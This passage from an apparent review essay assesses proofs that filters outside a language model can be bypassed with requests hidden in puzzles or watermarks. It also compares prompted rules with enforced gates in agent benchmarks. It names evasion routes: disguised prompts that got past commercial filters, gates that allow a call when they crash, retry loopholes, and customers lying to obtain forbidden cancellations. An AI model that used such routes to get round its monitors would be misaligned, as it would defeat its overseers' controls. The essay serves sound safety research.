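- The innocent prompts vary enough to leave room for a puzzle.
- The filter has to let innocent prompts through, since blocking everything would also stop the attack.
- The filter can't inspect the model's internal workings while it is in use.
- The filter is much faster than the model.
- Repeated squaring has no fast shortcut for someone who doesn't know the primes.

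Nobody has proved the last condition, though decades of experience support it. A large quantum computer would break this type of puzzle. Newer puzzles may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof works with those puzzles.

In lecture notes from MIT (2026), "much faster" means that the filter runs in time t^ε when the model runs in time t, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The theorem shows that some such ε exists but doesn't give its value. For a model that takes 10^12 steps, t^ε would be a million steps if ε were 0.5, and about 63 billion, or 6% of the model's running time, if ε were 0.9. In either case, the theorem doesn't cover a filter that takes half as long as the model. The 2026 version's conclusion that resources for safety "must match or exceed" those for capability therefore goes further than the proof.

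### Checking the answer, or rewriting the prompt

If a harmful prompt gets past the input filter, an output filter that recognises harmful answers might still block the response. This is possible in the construction above because the second model answers the locked request in plain text.

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about filtering outputs. It applies even to filters that run for longer than the model, but only when the harm takes still more computation to detect. They construct a model that hides a puzzle in its answers, and a measure of harm that depends on the puzzle's contents. No efficient filter can distinguish the harmful answers from safe ones. Unlike the re-encoding argument of Glukhov and colleagues, this doesn't require the model and the recipient to share a secret, because anyone can solve the puzzle with enough time.

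The limit matters only when harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are easy to build for obvious harms. They give a realistic example of a hard case, a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from clients with certain characteristics. An email that mentions the neighbour's operation in plain words is much easier to judge.

A filter could also reword every prompt to try to destroy any request hidden in it. Ball and colleagues prove that this can fail too, by relating it to watermarking, which marks a text in a way that survives editing. If a watermark can survive every edit the filter is allowed to make, a hidden request can survive in the same way.

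### Whether the constructed models matter

The obvious objection to these theorems is that nobody would build a model that looks for puzzles in its prompts and obeys what it finds. The 2025 version acknowledges that its models behave in a contrived way. Its theorem establishes that such models exist, not that any commercial model is one of them. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the results when it says they "should always hold for any filter-based alignment system".

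Ball and colleagues reply that an outside organisation without access to a model's weights needs a filter that works for any model. This is a good answer for a regulator who wants to certify one filter for every model, since a single counterexample defeats that guarantee. It is a weaker answer for a developer who needs a filter for one known model. But the developer can't easily show that the model has no unwanted hidden behaviour, because people still understand little about how these models work internally.

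The 2025 version also cites cryptography, where weaknesses that once seemed artificial have led to real attacks. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. The example is a good reason not to dismiss a contrived proof, but it is weak evidence of how often such proofs lead to practical attacks.

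Experiments with ordinary models are more persuasive. Quanta Magazine describes a study from October 2025 in which the filters of several commercial models let through disguised requests that the models could decipher and answer. The models did this using their general ability to follow instructions, without a hidden mode built in, while the filters were too weak to undo the disguise. The study confirms that a gap in ability between filter and model can be dangerous, but it doesn't show that a stronger filter, or one that also reads the answers, would fail.

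Ball and colleagues conclude that "safety cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals". This is well supported as a claim about guarantees for every possible model, when the filter must recognise harmful text and has much less computing power than the model or the people who use its output. It doesn't apply to a filter that reads the model's internal activations, as Anthropic's probes do. Once a model has deciphered a hidden request, signs of it may appear in those activations, and a probe could detect them using little compute, without deciphering the request again.

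The conclusion is also too broad if "safety" includes limits on what an agent can do. The gate that enforces the daily payment cap is outside the model and never reads the request, so hiding a request in a puzzle can't get a payment past it.

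## Experiments that compare instructions with enforcement on the same tasks

A gate outside the model can guarantee that no payment breaks the daily cap, but the guarantee doesn't show how enforcement affects the rest of the assistant's work. Researchers can measure that effect by running the same model on the same tasks twice, once with the rules only in the prompt and once with a mechanism that enforces them. IH-BENCHMARK tested only prompted rules, so it doesn't measure this effect.

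Four studies from 2026 compare instructions with enforcement on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. An agent talks to a simulated customer, must follow a written company policy, and uses tools to read and change records. The baseline agent has the policy in its prompt, but nothing enforces it. A program scores each run, mainly by comparing the final records with the correct ones.

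### Gates that check the records

The airline tools in tau2-bench carry out any well-formed request. If the agent tries to cancel a booking against policy, the tool cancels it and returns no error. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures were silent in this way.

They added four short programs that compare each proposed change with the current records. These gates block ineligible cancellations, wrong baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent hasn't read. When a gate blocks a change, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. All the runs below used the same 50 airline tasks.

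| Agent | Runs per task | Success, policy in prompt only (%) | Success with gates (%) | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 29.6 | 42.0 | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| GPT-4o mini, repeated with new random seeds | 15 | 30.8 | 43.1 | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 61.2 | 71.6 | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

Blocking violations can raise task success because a forbidden change often ruins the task. The gates also made GPT-4o mini more consistent, raising the share of tasks it completed in all five runs from 8.0% to 26.0%. The gates blocked at least one call in 33% of GPT-4o mini's runs and 17% of GPT-5.2's. The GPT-5.2 result is weaker evidence because its interval almost reaches zero and Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat the test.

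On one task, however, the gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o mini, which failed all five runs. The study leaves open whether stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. The researchers also tested the gates on the same tasks they had written them for.

The retail tools in tau2-bench already reject many forbidden changes. On eight retail tasks, success went from 62.5% to 57.8% when gates were added, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a bug that blocked corrected requests. A developer who controls the tools can build such rules into them instead of adding a separate gate.

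### A null result on the same benchmark

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, found no significant benefit from gates. Im ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini as agents on 50 airline and 40 retail tasks, three times in each of four set-ups, for a total of 2,160 episodes. In 11.1% of episodes without gates (95% interval 6.1% to 16.5%), the agent changed a record when the task called for no change. The rate was 19.3% for airline tasks and 0.8% for retail tasks.

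Only the strictest set-up could block a change. It checked each proposed change, asked for up to two corrections, and ended the episode if the agent's proposal still failed. Im paired its runs with runs without gates:

- **Airline, GPT-4.1:** nine pairs had a forbidden change only without gates, and nine only with them.
- **Airline, GPT-4.1 mini:** the counts were 11 and 4, which could easily be chance (p = 0.12).
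- **Retail, GPT-4.1:** in 17 pairs, the agent was right about whether to make a change only without gates, compared with four only with them. The p-value was 0.03, or 0.24 after correction for the eight comparisons in the study.

These gates relied on a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, which received at most the last 20 messages of the conversation, cut to 800 characters each, and only the last eight if the result was still too long. In one retail episode, the order's status began at character 950 of a tool result, so the cut removed it. The model rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it found no confirmation of that status. In another episode, the shortened conversation left out the step in which the customer proved their identity.

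Im didn't repair the gates and rerun the study, so nobody knows how much of the result these omissions explain. The finding is evidence against a judge that lacks the facts it needs. It doesn't contradict Reddy and colleagues, whose gates read the records directly, and it fits with Ray's live reruns, in which the stronger of two judges had no significant effect on attacks. It doesn't prove that the gates were useless, since a fall from 11 to 4 would be valuable if real.

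The same study is a reason to be careful with experiments scored by language models. Two human annotators confirmed 11 forbidden changes in a sample of 120 episodes. A GPT-4.1 mini judge passed all 11, even with the policy in its prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol passed six of them without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also rejected 40 of the 55 episodes the annotators considered fully correct.

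### Rules about the order of steps

Many telecom rules in tau2-bench concern the order of steps. The agent has to diagnose a phone fault, tell the customer which setting to change, and then check that the change worked. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) classifies 54% of the telecom policy's requirements as order-bound, compared with 4.7% for the airline policy and 3.6% for the retail policy. Some telecom tasks require no change to company records, so a gate on such changes would have nothing to check.

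PolicyGuide first uses a language model to turn the policy into a graph of steps. Before the agent answers each customer message, a second model, the guide, finds the first unfinished step and sends the agent an instruction for what to do next. Kang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as both agent and guide. They compared this setup with a baseline, the same agent with no guard, and with PolicyGuard, an earlier system in which a model checks only proposed changes to records. The scores below are the share of tasks that succeeded in all four runs.

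| Domain | Tasks | No guard (%) | PolicyGuard (%) | PolicyGuide (%) | PolicyGuide's gain over no guard in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 16.0 (2.0 to 30.0) |
| Retail | 114 | 59.6 | 60.5 | 61.4 | 1.8 (−7.0 to 10.5) |
| Telecom | 114 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 61.4 | 42.1 (31.6 to 52.6) |

The telecom baseline is low partly because the score requires four successes. In an average run, the unguarded agent completed 38.4% of telecom tasks, while the agent with PolicyGuide completed 86.6%.

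The gain on telecom required both the graph and the separate guide. On a subset of 40 tasks, the unguarded agent scored 25.0%. Putting the graph in its prompt raised the score to 32.5%, a guide using the original policy text raised it to 35.0%, and a guide using the graph raised it to 67.5%. In retail, putting the graph in the agent's prompt lowered the score from 57.5% to 35.0%.

PolicyGuide intercepts the first unauthorised change after each customer message but then lets the agent try again, so it does not strictly enforce the policy. When Kang and colleagues forced an immediate retry in 13 saved conversations, all 13 forbidden changes went through. The rise from 19.3% to 61.4% is therefore mainly evidence that well-timed instructions from a second model help. Even with PolicyGuide, the agent still skipped steps. On the 40-task subset, 142 of 160 runs ended correctly, but only 90 also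 followed the required procedure. Without PolicyGuide, 79 runs ended correctly and 28 also followed the procedure. PolicyGuide added $0.34 to $0.56 per conversation and made conversations take more than five times as long.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) tests JevAct, which combines program checks on the records with a small model that answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation. All eight agents tested on telecom tasks improved, and the share of tasks they completed in all three runs rose by 16.9 points on average. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent without JevAct, rose from 74.6% to 82.5% with it. On airline tasks, four agents improved by this measure and two got worse.

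The telecom gain disappeared when gpt-oss-120b played the customer instead of GPT-4.1 (−1.8 points, 95% interval −7.9 to 4.4). Kang and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 as the customer, so their large telecom gain needs the same test.

### Tool calls and the operating system

Coding agents can run scripts, so a check on tool calls may miss what a script does. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared several places to put the check. They took 38 rules, such as "run tests before committing", from the instruction files of real software projects. For each rule, an agent produced two sequences of actions that followed it and three that broke it, 190 in total. The violations occurred in a direct tool call, inside a script, or behind a command that looked harmless.

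An agent based on Qwen3.6-27B then continued from each sequence for up to five steps under five kinds of enforcement. A violation counted as corrected if the agent returned to compliance.

| Mechanism | Violations left uncorrected (of 114) | Compliant sequences disrupted (of 76) | Correct outcomes overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model approves each tool call | 70 | 28 | 48.4 |
| Fixed patterns applied to tool calls | 76 | 28 | 45.3 |
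| FIDES, which tracks information flow between tools | 73 | 24 | 48.9 |
| Operating-system enforcement without an explanation | 87 | 1 | 53.7 |
| ActPlane: operating-system enforcement with an explanation | 28 | 18 | 75.8 |

ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while the three methods that worked on tool calls detected 34% to 40%. Those methods did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but missed nearly all the hidden ones. ActPlane tracks processes, files and network connections in the operating system, so it can also catch a forbidden action inside a script.

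Zheng and colleagues report no confidence intervals for these results. Repeating the experiment with a DeepSeek model produced the same ranking, with ActPlane at 77.4%. A language model scored the outcomes. Im's findings would make this a concern, but the researchers agreed with its scores in every case they reviewed, including 50 chosen at random.

This experiment compares enforcement methods with one another and has no condition in which the rule is only in the prompt. Two other tests have a baseline without enforcement. On 21 coding tasks, ActPlane raised a compliance score by just 2.8 points. On 361 workplace tasks designed to lead to unsafe actions, the agent acted unsafely in 106 without enforcement, and ActPlane stopped it in 78 of those. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks in which the agent had acted safely without it.

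### Errors in translating written rules

For the comparison of mechanisms, Claude Opus 4.6 translated the 38 written rules into ones that software could enforce. Overly broad translations caused 17 of ActPlane's 18 disruptions of compliant work, and overly narrow ones let violations through. Zheng and colleagues showed the model the 28 failed cases and let it revise each rule once, which fixed 26 of the cases. They reran only those 28, so the revised rules might do less well on new violations or disrupt more compliant work.

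In a separate test, an agent using GPT-5.5 translated 607 policies, and all of them compiled by the second attempt. But a policy can compile even if "run the full test suite" has been translated into the wrong command for that project. Among policies that software could check from outside the model, 73.6% depended on details of the project or the current task.

ActPlane could also express only 607 (45%) of the 1,361 policies that Zheng and colleagues found in the instruction files of 64 projects. Another 38% required checking a file's contents, and 17% concerned matters such as reasoning or tone, which leave no trace in the operating system.

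*Think Before You Act* tested code checks that Claude Opus 4.6 had translated from the policy. On airline tasks not used to write or repair the checks, they wrongly flagged 11.3% of correct changes at first and 1.4% after one round of repairs. One bug made the code treat the error message "User not found" as a customer record.

Even a faithful translation of the airline's policy into questions can miss errors. Of 101 incorrect changes, 42 failed none of JevAct's compiled questions, because those questions covered the policy but not the customer's request.

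Reddy and colleagues also checked how often each gate was correct to block a change. All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were.

### Schemas for auction catalogues

Format is easier to enforce, but the benefit still varies between models. In *Lot Machine Multimodal Lot Extraction from Auction Catalogs*, Zinnen, Mund and colleagues (2026) had models turn each item on scanned pages of German auction catalogues into a JSON record. The test set contained 1,378 items on 152 pages. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the structure and text of each record match a human-checked version.

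| Model | Schema in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| InternVL3.5 30B | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| InternVL3 8B, compressed to run locally | No valid JSON | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.6 35B, compressed to run locally | No valid JSON | 0.72 |

Enforcement made the compressed local models usable. For the other models, the differences were small, and Zinnen and colleagues report no confidence intervals or repeated runs, so these differences could be due to chance. The enforced runs also left the schema out of the prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement. The small gains may not carry over to larger schemas, since enforcement produced fewer valid outputs overall in ExtractBench.

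Some records that fit the schema still contained errors of meaning. One catalogue lists a "Barockstuhl" (baroque chair), and "baroque" could belong in the field for description, date or object type. The schema accepts all three, and a single annotator decided which one counted as correct.

### Why the results differ

Enforcement prevents few violations if the model rarely commits them. Without gates, Im's retail agents made only two forbidden changes in 240 episodes, so gates could prevent almost nothing but could still disrupt plenty of legitimate work. For GPT-4o mini on airline tasks, Reddy and colleagues' gates blocked something on 26 of the 50 tasks, and success on those tasks rose by 19.2 points, which accounts for about 10 of the 12.4 points gained overall. A developer can estimate the possible benefit in advance by running a gate that only records what it would have blocked.

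Results also depend on whether the check can access the facts that determine whether a rule is met. Whether a customer may cancel usually depends on the booking record, which a program can read. In a single run of the 50 airline tasks with GPT-4.1, *Think Before You Act* reports success rates of 50.0% without checks, 57.1% with only the model's questions, 68.0% with only program checks, and 72.0% with both. Each task counts for two percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little. PolicyGuard's check came too late for most telecom rules, because an agent can skip a diagnostic step long before it proposes a change.

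How the agent responds to a block depends heavily on whether it is told the reason. Without explanations, ActPlane's operating-system checks still detected 75.4% of violations, but the agent returned to compliance after only 31.4% of those detections. With explanations, it did so after 97.7%. Explanations probably also make agents act on mistaken verdicts, since the number of compliant sequences that were disrupted rose from 1 to 18 when explanations were given.

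Some of the benefit may come from giving the model a second chance. *Think Before You Act* includes a test in which the software sent back every change once without checking it. This did not help GPT-4.1 in the single airline run. For gpt-oss-120b, it raised the share of tasks completed in all three runs from 32% to 42%, as much as the full system did. Reddy and colleagues did not separate the effect of blocking a call from the effect of the message that came with it, so a second chance could also explain part of their gain.

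### Attackers who adapt to the defence

None of these experiments had an attacker who studied the defence and changed tactics to defeat it. Kang and colleagues came closest, with 20 airline tasks in which simulated customers made false claims to obtain forbidden changes. The customers succeeded in 20.0% of runs against the unguarded agent and 8.7% against PolicyGuide, or about 16 and 7 of 80 runs. These rates cover only one set of simulated customers. An attacker who knew that PolicyGuide lets an immediate retry through would try to exploit this.

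Other systems have similar gaps in enforcement. After a limited number of revisions, JevAct carries out the agent's next proposal without checking it. Reddy and colleagues' gates allow a call if the gate crashes. This avoids false blocks in ordinary use but gives an attacker a reason to look for inputs that cause crashes. The agent that wrote ActPlane's test violations had no access to the enforcement rules, so it couldn't tailor its actions to them. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against running the standard Git program would not stop a different program that does the same job.

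How a gate works is better evidence than its average score of whether it will stop an attacker who adapts. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so at most once in 16. Sixteen successes alone would be weak evidence, but the cancellation gate, like the one for the daily cap, checks the records regardless of what the customer says.
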